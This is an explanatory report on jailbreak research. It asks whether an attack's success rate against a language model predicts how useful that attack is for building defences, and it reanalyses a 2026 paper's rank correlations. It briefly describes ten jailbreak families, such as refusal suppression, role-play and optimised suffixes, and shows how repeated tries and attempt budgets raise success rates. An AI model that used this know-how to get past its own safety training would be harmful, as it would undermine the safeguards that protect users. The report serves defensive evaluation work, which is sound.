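# How Well Attack Success Rates Predict the Practical Importance of Attacks on Language Models

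## What do an attack's success rate and its value to a defender measure?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, will follow a malicious instruction about as readily as a harmless one if they have no safeguards. Developers therefore train them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud, weapons or harassment. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what those safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers have published many jailbreaks and mostly compare them by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides that the attack worked.

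A defender deciding which attacks to study may care about something other than success rate. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked ten kinds of attack by success rate, then by how safe a model became after they built a defence from each one. The two rankings matched only weakly. How much we can conclude from this depends on how the two numbers are defined, and each definition involves more choices than the number's name suggests.

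### Safeguards

In *HarmBench*, a framework for testing attacks and defences side by side, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) distinguish safeguards built into a model from those added around it. Safety training changes the model itself. Developers take a model that can already hold a conversation and train it further, on examples or on people's ratings of its answers, until it declines harmful requests. Filters that screen what users type and what the model writes back are added around the model. In July 2026, Anthropic described the safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5, which combine safety training with classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous use), limits on who gets access, and monitoring after the fact.

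In this literature, an "undefended" model has its ordinary safety training but no added defence. Some models do run in this configuration. When Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, it reported that the models had run without the usual classifiers and monitoring but with their safety training intact, unlike the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes uses in testing. An undefended model can therefore still refuse many requests, and an attack's success rate against it measures how well the attack gets past safety training alone.

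### How a test of an attack runs

The tester starts with a list of harmful requests. Zhou and his co-authors' experiments mainly draw on the list in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which has 100 requests for misuse in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, each request paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The attack then rewrites each harmful request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, calls the original a seed prompt and the rewritten version an attack prompt. The target model answers the attack prompt, and the judge compares the answer with what was originally requested.

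Chao and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

Whether a jailbreak counts as successful depends on the judge, so a different judge gives a different set of successful jailbreaks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of automatic judge, which can disagree badly about the same attack. A keyword judge counts any answer that contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. A fine-tuned classifier, trained on human preferences between answers, gives each answer a risk score. A general-purpose language model with written marking instructions assesses whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

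Even a judge that makes no mistakes needs a standard for success, and the usual standard is lower than a newcomer might expect. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model did the harmful thing or clearly tried to. A request for malicious code succeeds even if the code doesn't run. They chose this standard to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its general competence, and it seems right for that purpose. But the resulting rate measures how often a model attempts harmful tasks, so a weak model that writes useless answers will score as badly as a strong one that writes dangerous ones.

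Last comes the counting. Suppose there are n requests, and the attack gets at most K tries at each. K is the attempt budget. Write qᵢ for the i-th request, yᵢₜ for the model's answer on try number t, and J for the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Following Nguyen and colleagues, let sᵢ equal 1 if J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one try t ≤ K, and 0 otherwise. Then

attack success rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

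This success rate is a fraction of requests, not of responses. Suppose an attack gets five tries at each of 100 requests. A request counts the same whether the attack succeeds on the first try or only on the fifth. If the attack succeeds on 35 requests, the rate is 35%, however many of the individual responses were refusals. Allowing more tries can raise the rate but never lower it. Mazeika and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which divides by the number of attack prompts, so two papers can report an "attack success rate" with different denominators.

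An undefended model's rate of unsafe answers under attack is easy to confuse with its rate when nobody is attacking it. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems (ones whose parameters anybody can download) on both plain seed prompts and attack prompts. The plain prompts drew unsafe answers 11.08% of the time, and the attack prompts 18.65%. Only the difference, about 7.6 percentage points, came with the attacks. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the plain ones. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including that a system may have learned to recognise what jailbreaks look like and refuse prompts that resemble them.

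An attack's success rate also depends on the model it is run against. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model and every model was weak against at least one attack. Zhou and colleagues rank their ten categories by success rate without defenses on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and there is no particular reason to expect the same order on another model.

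### The ten attack categories

The ten categories, in plain terms, are these:

- **Base64 encoding:** the request arrives in a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits.
- **Role-play:** a persona or a fictional scene surrounds the request.
- **Prefix injection:** instructions placed ahead of the request try to override the model's safety rules.
- **Refusal suppression:** the prompt tells the model not to refuse, apologise or moralise.
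- **JSON format:** the prompt asks for the answer as fields of structured data, where an ordinary refusal fits less naturally.
- **Affirmative prefix:** the model's answer starts with words of agreement, and the model carries on from there.
- **Past tense:** the request becomes a question about history.
- **Low-resource language:** the request comes in a language for which little training text exists.
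- **Style transfer:** the prompt asks for the harmful content in a particular style or genre.
- **Optimised suffix:** an automatic search finds a string of text to add to the end of the request.

Each of the ten categories is a family of attacks, and Zhou and colleagues give each family one success rate and one defensive value. The optimised suffix family alone pools three published methods. Someone who implemented the same families differently could well get different numbers.

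### Defensive value, step by step

The second ranking requires a measure of how useful an attack is to someone building a defence. Zhou and colleagues call their measure "defender-centric utility", which this report shortens to "defensive value". They define it for sets of attacks, with single attacks as a special case.

For any set S of attacks from the full list, v(S) is the score, between 0 and 1, that a defended system gets on a test set of jailbreak prompts. The defence is built only from examples collected by running the attacks in S, and none of the test prompts are used to build it. Otherwise, a defence that had merely memorised its own examples would score very well. If S contains one attack a, v({a}) is that attack's single-attack value, which the second ranking uses. If S is empty, v(S) is the score of the undefended model.

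Everything else about the set-up stays fixed while S varies: the target model, the way of building the defence, the test prompts, the scoring rule. Zhou and colleagues bundle all of this into a "setting", which they write as θ, and they are explicit that they don't expect an attack to have one value across all settings. They use three:

| Target model | Defence | What the authors use the setting for |
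|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | In-context defence | Comparing undefended success rates with single-attack values |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adversarial training | Learning to predict v(S) for selections nobody has tested |
| Ministral-3-8B | In-context defence | Choosing the best two or four attacks, with a penalty for over-refusal |

Defensive value takes much more work to measure than a success rate. Ten categories allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections, and each needs its own defence and round of tests. The authors measured 300 of these selections in the Qwen setting.

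### One measurement under in-context defence

An in-context defence puts examples of attacks being refused into the model's prompt. The technique comes from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Collect some harmful requests x₁, …, xₖ and safe replies y₁, …, yₖ. If f is the original model, the defended model g answers a user's query by running

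g(query) = f(x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, query).

The defense places a few example refusals before the user's query, without changing the model's weights. To measure the single-attack value of style transfer, for example, Zhou and colleagues take style-transfer attack prompts made from JailbreakBench requests, pair them with refusals, and put the pairs before every query. They then test how well Llama-3-8B resists held-out attack prompts from JailbreakBench and from SORRY-Bench, another collection of requests that a model should refuse.

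Wei and colleagues tested the defence on Vicuna, an open chat model. Against optimised suffixes that they had developed on other models, one refusal example cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 12%, and two cut it to 4%. Against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, two examples cut the rate only from 59% to 48%. So as early as 2023, the measured value of a defence depended heavily on which attacks were used to test it.

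The same paper has a rough theory of why so few examples are enough. Treat the model's answers as a mixture: with weight λ they come from a harmful way of answering, and with weight 1 − λ from a safe one. Each refusal example is more probable under the safe way than under the harmful way, by a factor of more than e^Δ for some Δ above zero, so every added example multiplies the odds in favour of safety. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of that of a purely safe model, it suffices that

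k ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

For a model with decent safety training, λ is close to zero, so the middle term is also close to zero. The last term grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

The formula has no term for where the examples come from. Wei and colleagues used plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak around them. Under the theory, any two harmful requests are equally good examples, provided that Δ holds for both. Zhou and colleagues build their examples from the chosen attacks, so they presuppose that the choice makes a difference. If it does, the reason must lie in Δ or in some failure of the theory's assumptions. One of these is that, within either way of answering, earlier conversation has no effect on the next answer, which seems a strong assumption to make about a language model.

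The rest of the prompt matters too. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of adding example exchanges to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. When the system prompt told the model that it was a safe assistant, the examples raised the rate of safe responses by 2.0% on average. When it told the model to generate safe responses, the examples lowered that rate by 6.6% on average, and by as much as 21.2%. They suggest that examples reinforce an identity but draw attention away from an instruction. Whether or not that explanation is right, the same set of examples could help one deployment and harm another, and a defender can't tell which from v(S) measured in a single setting.

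### The same measurement under adversarial training

Adversarial training goes further and changes the model. Developers train it again on attack prompts paired with safe responses. Zhou and colleagues take the approach from Mazeika and colleagues, whose version shows the moving parts. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, and an automatic search keeps revising them against the current state of the model, so that the model never trains against stale attacks. Each training step combines three aims:

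1. lower the probability of the compliant answer that the attack is after;
2. raise the probability of a fixed refusal;
3. keep up ordinary conversation, using a standard set of harmless dialogues.

The run took 500 steps and 16 hours on a machine with eight data-centre processors. Afterwards, optimised-suffix attacks, the kind used in training, succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the sturdier models in the comparison. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a defender may need to train on several diverse attacks to get protection that generalises. This is a good reason to define v on sets of attacks, since an attack may add less to a set that already contains a similar one.

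Zhou and colleagues measure v(S) under adversarial training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on data generated by the selected attacks, then testing the new model on held-out JailbreakBench attacks. Each new selection requires another round of fine-tuning.

Testers evaluate both kinds of defence by measuring an attack success rate. The first ranking orders attacks by their success against the undefended model, and the second orders them by how much a defence made from each attack lowers the success of the test attacks. Both rankings therefore depend on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that how effective a defence looks depends on how one defines and detects a successful jailbreak. A lenient or erratic judge can distort either ranking, and may distort the two differently.

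Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their framework suits only defences that depend on the chosen attacks. If a developer adds a fixed reminder to be safe to every prompt, the system is the same whichever attacks are on the list, so v(S) is not worth measuring.

### Over-refusal and the final score

A defender who cares only about stopping jailbreaks can make the model refuse everything. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, point out that such a model would be harmless but useless. XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process or where to buy a can of coke. Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%.

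Added defences can also cause over-refusal, and ordinary tests of usefulness may miss it. In experiments from *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, two prompt-based defences left the refusal rate under 1% on standard reasoning, mathematics and coding questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found practically no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032), so neither rate can be inferred from the other. One model refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. As a "safety margin", Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably innocent, and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

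For the Ministral setting, Zhou and colleagues therefore combine two scores:

U = 0.8 × robustness score + 0.2 × (1 − over-refusal rate).

The robustness score is the relative reduction in attack success compared with the undefended model, limited to the range 0 to 1. The over-refusal rate is measured on XSTest. Ministral with no defence scores U = 0.196. Its robustness score is zero because it is the baseline, so its entire U score comes from the over-refusal term, which implies an over-refusal rate of 2%.

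These weights penalise over-refusal rather mildly. A model that refused every request would get a robustness score of 1 and an over-refusal rate of 1, giving U = 0.8. Defences built from random pairs of attacks averaged 0.62 and the best pair reached 0.85, so total refusal would beat the typical defence and come close to the best pair. A defence that adds ten percentage points of over-refusal loses 0.02, which an extra 0.025 on the robustness score would offset. That may be reasonable for some deployments, but the penalty looks far too small for a general chatbot. Because the robustness score is cut off at 0, a defence that makes the model easier to jailbreak also gets the same robustness score as one that does nothing.

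The comparison between success rates and single-attack values doesn't include even this penalty, because it comes from the Llama-3-8B setting, where the score depends on robustness alone. A defence that made Llama refuse every request would have received the maximum score there.

### Three senses of practical importance

When people call an attack important, they can mean that it has defensive value, because studying it helps to build a safer system. They can also mean that it enables serious harm, or that real attackers can easily get hold of it and use it. An attack can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an old and famous trick that most models now resist takes no skill to try and does hardly any damage, but it might still supply good refusal examples.

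Harm depends on what the attacker gains, and a success rate contains little information about that. Mazeika and colleagues checked a sample of 20 requests from AdvBench, an older and widely used list, and found that ten minutes with a search engine was enough to satisfy half of them. AdvBench also supplied 18 of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. An attack that gets a model to answer requests like the ones satisfied by searching has beaten its safety training, but has given the attacker only what a short search would have provided. Maple and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a category of harm, from an attack, which is a mechanism for bringing it about, and from risk, which combines how likely the harmful outcome is with how severe it would be.

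Ease of use is also separate, and Anthropic scores it on its own axes in its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. Two of the four axes cover what the attacker gets: how far the jailbreak takes them beyond their existing tools, and how many different tasks it works on. The other two cover how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and how easily somebody could obtain it. The ten categories differ greatly in effort. Refusal suppression takes a few typed sentences, while the optimised-suffix method that HarmBench used requires direct access to the model's internals. In 2024, that method took about 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to produce one attack prompt against a small model.

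## Do the two rankings agree?

Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.215 between their ranking of attacks by success rate and their ranking by single-attack value. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other, so 0.215 is weak. But the rankings cover only ten attack categories, so one or two of them can change the correlation a lot.

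### Two measures of rank agreement

Suppose a tester ranks six attacks by success rate and then by single-attack value:

| Attack | Success rank | Value rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Spearman's rho uses the last column. For n items without ties,

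rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The squared rank differences add up to 28 and n is 6, so rho = 1 − 168/210 = 0.2. If items tie, each gets the average of the places they occupy, and rho is then the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

Kendall's tau ignores the size of the differences and looks at pairs. Six attacks make 15 pairs. A and B disagree, because A succeeds more often but B is more valuable. So do A and C, A and F, C and F, D and F, and E and F. The other nine pairs come in the same order in both rankings, and

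tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs = (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out that the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau)/2, which is 40% here. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on whether small training experiments predict the results of large ones, reports the share of pairs in the right order instead of tau, since most people can understand "80% of pairs agree" without any statistics. It also notes that rho, unlike tau, takes account of how far apart the ranks are.

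In the example, attack F contributes 16 to the sum of squared rank differences, which is 28. If the tester had left F out, the other five attacks would have value ranks 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5, the sum would be 6, rho would be 0.7 and tau would be 0.6. Although nothing about A to E has changed, a reader would now conclude that success rate predicts value fairly well instead of hardly at all.

### The experiment on Llama-3-8B

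Zhou and colleagues recorded how often each of the ten attack categories succeeded on JailbreakBench requests against undefended Llama-3-8B. They then measured each category's single-attack value under in-context defence, on held-out prompts from JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench. They reasoned that if success rate reliably indicated defensive value, the two rankings should largely match.

Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.215 and Kendall's tau was 0.190. By the conversion above, the more successful of two attacks also made the better defence in about 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

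The paper charts all ten categories and gives exact numbers for three:

| Attack category | Undefended success rate | Success rank | Single-attack value | Value rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 0.620 | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 0.270 | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0.000 | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Optimised suffixes succeeded against Llama-3-8B more than twice as often as any other category of attack, but six other categories produced better defences. Role-play never succeeded, yet it produced the second-best defence. This is plausible because a refusal example might teach a model something even if the original attack would have failed. Refusal suppression ranked second for attack success and first for defence, so a defender who picked the two most successful categories would have included the most valuable one but missed role-play.

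The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests for these correlations. The calculations in the rest of this section use only the paper's published numbers and standard formulas, but they do not appear in the paper.

### Ties at zero

Role-play ranks ninth out of ten with a success rate of zero. A success rate can't be below zero, so the tenth category must have tied with it.

The published rho of 0.215 is possible only if there is a tie somewhere. When ten items have no ties, the sum of squared rank differences is always even, so the possible values of rho are about 0.012 apart, and the nearest are 0.212 and 0.224. Suppose that three categories had zero success and shared places eight, nine and ten, which gives each of them rank 9. Then a rho of 0.2147 is possible, and so is a tau of 0.190 if the three tied pairs are left out (25 pairs agree and 17 disagree, and 8/42 = 0.190).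 This arrangement fits both published coefficients and role-play's published rank. It is an inference, but it looks safe, and the next few calculations rely on it.

The success ranking does not distinguish among three of the ten categories, so any order among them would be arbitrary. If the experiment had separated them in the order most favourable to success rate, tau would have been 0.24 and rho 0.31. In the least favourable order, tau would have been 0.11 and rho 0.12.

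A single success would have put one of the three attacks ahead of the others, and a more lenient judge or a larger attempt budget might have done the same. An attack that fails on all 100 requests in JailbreakBench could still have a true success rate as high as about 3% on requests of that kind.

### How much depends on each category

With the three-way tie, the squared rank differences for the ten categories add up to 128. Role-play (49) and optimised suffix (36) account for about two-thirds of that total. The seven categories outside the table account for only 42, so at most one of them can have moved by five places or more. Zhou and colleagues call their three cases "representative" ranking shifts, but two of them are considerably larger than the typical shift.

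Tau makes it possible to work out what would happen if the experiment had left out any of the three tabulated categories, even without exact numbers for the other seven. Refusal suppression is a good example. It has the highest value, so it agrees with all eight categories that have lower success rates and disagrees only with optimised suffix. Taking it out removes eight agreeing pairs and one disagreeing pair. The same bookkeeping works for role-play and optimised suffix:

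| Categories included | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 25 | 17 | 0.19 |
| Without refusal suppression | 17 | 16 | 0.03 |
| Without optimised suffix | 22 | 11 | 0.33 |
| Without role-play | 24 | 11 | 0.37 |
| Without optimised suffix and role-play | 21 | 6 | 0.56 |

Leaving out one category can make the relation vanish or nearly double it. Leaving out two makes it fairly strong.

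None of this is a reason to prefer 0.56 to 0.19, because dropping the items that disagree most will raise any correlation, and both categories are real attacks that a defender might want to study. But the researchers also chose the ten categories. If they had entered the three optimised-suffix methods separately, or had merged role-play with style transfer (which also wraps the request in a fiction or genre), the headline figure would probably have changed, and it's hard to guess in which direction.

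### Ten attacks are a small sample

If success and value were unrelated, all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten categories would be equally likely, and many of them would produce a sizeable correlation by chance. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, rho for ten items has to reach 0.648, positive or negative, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two unrelated rankings would produce a rho at least as far from zero as 0.215 about 55% of the time.

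A confidence interval is more informative, because it also shows which strong relations the data can rule out. The calculation has three steps. First, transform rho so that its sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + 0.215)/(1 − 0.215)) = 0.218.

Next, work out the standard error. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, propose an improved one for Spearman's rho, which gives

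√((1 + 0.215²/2)/(10 − 3)) = 0.382.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the transformed estimate, from −0.531 to 0.968. Transforming back gives an interval for rho of about −0.5 to 0.75.

That interval includes a moderately strong tendency for successful attacks to make *worse* defences, no relation, and a positive relation strong enough that most defenders would be content to use success rate as a guide. It excludes correlations of 0.8 or 0.9. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against success rate being a near-perfect stand-in for defensive value, but very weak evidence about whether any weaker relation exists.

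MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, a statistics page from a brain-sciences unit in Cambridge, gives a rule of thumb that detecting a correlation r with at least 80% probability takes about 8/r² items, which here are attacks. The rule is for ordinary correlations, but it should be close enough for rank correlations. For a true correlation of 0.215, it gives 173 attacks. Estimating the correlation to within about 0.2 either way would take around 90. An experiment with ten attacks has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true correlation is nearly 0.8.

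Other researchers have had the same problem comparing short rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares two ways of scoring AI agents by how well their rankings match an outside measure of performance. Some of its benchmarks had only six or seven models, not many fewer than the ten attack categories here. One scoring method did better on every benchmark, but after 20,000 rounds of resampling the data, every interval included zero, and the paper treats them as exploratory.

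The confidence interval assumes that the ten categories are a random sample from a larger population of attacks, but the researchers chose them from the literature to cover several styles of jailbreak. If a defender cares about exactly these ten, the correlation is 0.215 and the choice of attacks adds no sampling error, although each of the twenty measured scores behind it has some error. A defender reading the paper almost certainly wants to know about attacks that aren't on the list, however, and a hand-picked sample of ten is a less reliable basis for that than a random one.

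### First and seventh place are close together

Ranks don't depend on the scale of the original scores, but they also don't show how far apart those scores are. First and second place in the success ranking are 35 percentage points apart. In the value ranking, first and seventh place differ by 0.058, so neighboring categories in the top seven are less than 0.01 apart on average.

If we treat each score as the share of test prompts that the defended model resisted, and the prompts as independent, telling 0.904 from 0.846 with the usual 95% confidence would take about 250 prompts for each defence. Telling refusal suppression (0.904) from role-play (0.890) would take about 3,600. These numbers are rough, because testing every defence on the same prompts reduces the number needed, while prompts from the same attack family tend to succeed or fail together, which increases it. The paper's table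 gives no standard errors, so it is difficult to say which of the top seven places are secure, but the top two could easily swap if the experiment were repeated.

A gap of 0.058 isn't necessarily trivial, though. On the same reading of the scores, the best defence let through 9.6% of the test prompts and the defence built from optimised suffixes let through 15.4%, which is 1.6 times as many. That difference would matter against an attacker with several tries. If the gap is real, a defender who relied on success rate to choose a single attack would end up with a weaker defence.

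Random error also pulls correlations towards zero. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, derives the expected tau between the rankings from two independent benchmarks of equal size. Agreement improves as the benchmarks grow, and faster when the models' scores are further apart and the measurements less noisy. In large benchmarks, the closest pair of models determines how quickly the remaining disagreement disappears. The derivation concerns two measurements of the same thing, so it doesn't apply exactly to success and value. But there too, when many scores are within 0.01 of each other, some disagreement is inevitable even if the underlying relation is strong.

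Measurement noise alone probably doesn't explain the low correlation, but noise together with the luck of which ten attacks were on the list could. Charles Spearman's correction gives a rough idea of how much noise matters. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √(a × b), where a and b are the correlations that the success and value rankings would each have with a repeat of themselves. Suppose a is 0.9 and b is only 0.5. Then even a perfect true correlation would show up as about 0.67, and the observed 0.215 would point to a true correlation of about 0.32. For the true correlation to be as high as 0.7, b would have to be only about 0.1, which would make the value ranking close to random.

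A value ranking that is close to random would mean that the choice of attack hardly matters for this defence on this model, so no predictor, including success rate, could do well. The top seven scores are compatible with a near-random ranking. The last three might not be, since they could be anywhere below 0.846. On Ministral-3-8B the choice clearly did matter, because the best pair of attacks scored far above the average random pair.

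### How far the finding extends

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the experiment that the attacks which break models best "are not necessarily those that most effectively improve defense utility". One counterexample is enough to support that claim, and even a small sample can provide one. Role-play never succeeded and had a value of 0.890, while optimised suffix succeeded 62% of the time and had a value of 0.846. The difference in success is far too large to be chance, though the difference in value might be. Even if the difference in value disappeared in a repeat, an attack that never worked would still have produced about as good a defence as the attack that worked most often. This is the most robust result in the comparison, and it doesn't depend on rho.

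The abstract goes further, describing success rankings as "weakly aligned" with defensive value and presenting this as a finding "across controlled utility landscapes and real LLM safety settings". The controlled landscapes are 90 artificial score tables that the researchers generated to test their methods for choosing attacks. They ran no attacks to make these tables, so the tables contain no success rates to compare with defensive value. The rank comparison comes from one model with one type of defence.

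The two rankings also use different sets of requests. The success ranking comes from JailbreakBench alone, while the value ranking also uses SORRY-Bench. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from the requests rather than from any difference between breaking a model and defending it. A cleaner test would compute both rankings on the same requests, or first check how well the success rankings on JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench match.

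There is also little reason to expect 0.215 to hold for other defences, such as adversarial training. An attack that never succeeds might be a good example in a prompt but nearly useless as training data, because the model already gives the safe answer that the training would reward. If so, success rate would predict value better under adversarial training than it did here. Zhou and colleagues published no comparison with success rates for their adversarial-training setting.

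## Is the success rate stable enough to rank attacks?

Zhou and colleagues compared ten attack categories, using one success rate for each, measured under one testing procedure. If a different judge or a larger attempt budget would have ranked the categories differently, the correlation of 0.215 reflects the procedure as much as the attacks.

Several papers from 2026 report how the ranking of attacks shifts when part of the test procedure changes, and the size of the shift depends a lot on which part. Running the same test again mostly gives the same order. Changing the number of tries moves some attacks several places. Changing the judge can come close to reversing the ranking.

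### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) treat a measured success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a harmful goal drawn from some population of goals. They argue that measured rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are comparable quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its underlying probability.

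They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If a researcher compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the result as evidence for the new drug. More patients or a tighter confidence interval wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things. They argue that published comparisons of jailbreaks regularly have this flaw.

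The second condition can fail because of the requests as well as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these requests got a "successful" answer without a jailbreak. One was a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one was for something that clearly violated OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Requests like these raise every attack's success rate without showing that any attack bypassed the model's safeguards.

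### More tries

Suppose that an attack has probability p of succeeding on a request each time it tries, and that the tries are independent. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

At p = 0.01, this is 1% for one try, about 39% for 50 tries and 98% for 392.

The last number comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an optimised-suffix attack. But their method generated 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The suffix attack got one answer per request. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would score about 98% under the first procedure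 and 1% under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives the suffix attack 392 tries, using suffixes from the 500 its search produces.

They also checked whether the random settings had made the model more vulnerable. On two Llama 2 models, they drew 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% for almost all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose with the temperature, the main setting for randomness. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above it, and a small chance on each try becomes a large chance over 49 tries.

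A success rate measured with one try per request can't be converted into a rate for many tries without knowing how success is spread over the requests. Suppose one model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the rest, while another complies with every request one time in five. The attack success rate with one try is 20% for both. With 49 tries, it is still 20% for the first model but nearly 100% for the second.

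The simplest attack is to repeat the same request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat each of the 160 requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for their best jailbreak on this model, also with about 50 tries, and under 60% for most of the others. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. It seems fair to expect any new jailbreak to clearly beat plain repetition.

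But some of that 83% may be due to the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, with 100 answers to each of 50 unchanged requests. Llama 2 7B's success rate was 100% with a keyword judge, 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a language model using a written rubric, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Many of the extra successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

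### Rankings at equal budgets

The obvious remedy is to give every attack the same number of tries. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 attacks by limiting how many times each could call the target model. It used calls as the measure because every attack has to make them, anyone can count them, and commercial providers limit them and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones.

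Eight of the attacks can make use of extra calls. These are their ranks at three budgets, with success rates averaged over five models and 100 requests from JailbreakBench:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, then nesting in another task | 1 (40.4%) | 1 (83.8%) | 1 (99.4%) |
| Tree search by a second model | 2 (16.4%) | 2 (36.4%) | 4 (71.6%) |
| Random perturbation | 3 (9.2%) | 4 (27.2%) | 2 (78.6%) |
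| Library of learned strategies | 4 (6.8%) | 5 (26.6%) | 5 (60.6%) |
| Mutation of templates | 5 (5.6%) | 7 (17.4%) | 8 (39.8%) |
| Archive of diverse prompts | 6 (2.2%) | 6 (24.4%) | 3 (77.2%) |
| Genetic search | 7 (2.0%) | 8 (10.0%) | 7 (44.2%) |
| Iterative refinement by a second model | 8 (0.8%) | 3 (29.8%) | 6 (54.4%) |

Iterative refinement goes from last to third to sixth as the call budget grows, presumably because it needs a few of the target's replies to work with and then stops finding better prompts. Spearman's rho, calculated from the table, is 0.67 between one call and 100 calls and 0.62 between one call and five, which is moderate agreement. The most successful attack is the same at every budget, but a defender who wanted the top three would get different answers depending on the budget.

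He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the models, and the curves kept their general shape. The resampling reused existing answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if they ran the attacks again or changed the judge.

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can also differ in how much computing they use. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rewriting attack passed 60% success with a single call to the target, but only after its helper model had run 17 times on average. Iterative refinement needed 13 calls to the target but only about seven to its helper. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare attacks by counting the arithmetic operations that all the models involved perform. On each of the nine models where they ran three attacks directly, picking hand-written templates at random took the least computing to reach 50% success.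 But on three of those models, iterative refinement had a higher success rate than the templates after ten steps. On Qwen3-4B, for example, refinement reached 98% and templates 86%, though refinement used about one and a half times as much computing to reach 50%.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead build the cost into the success rate. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores

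1 − 0.2 × (k/N)²,
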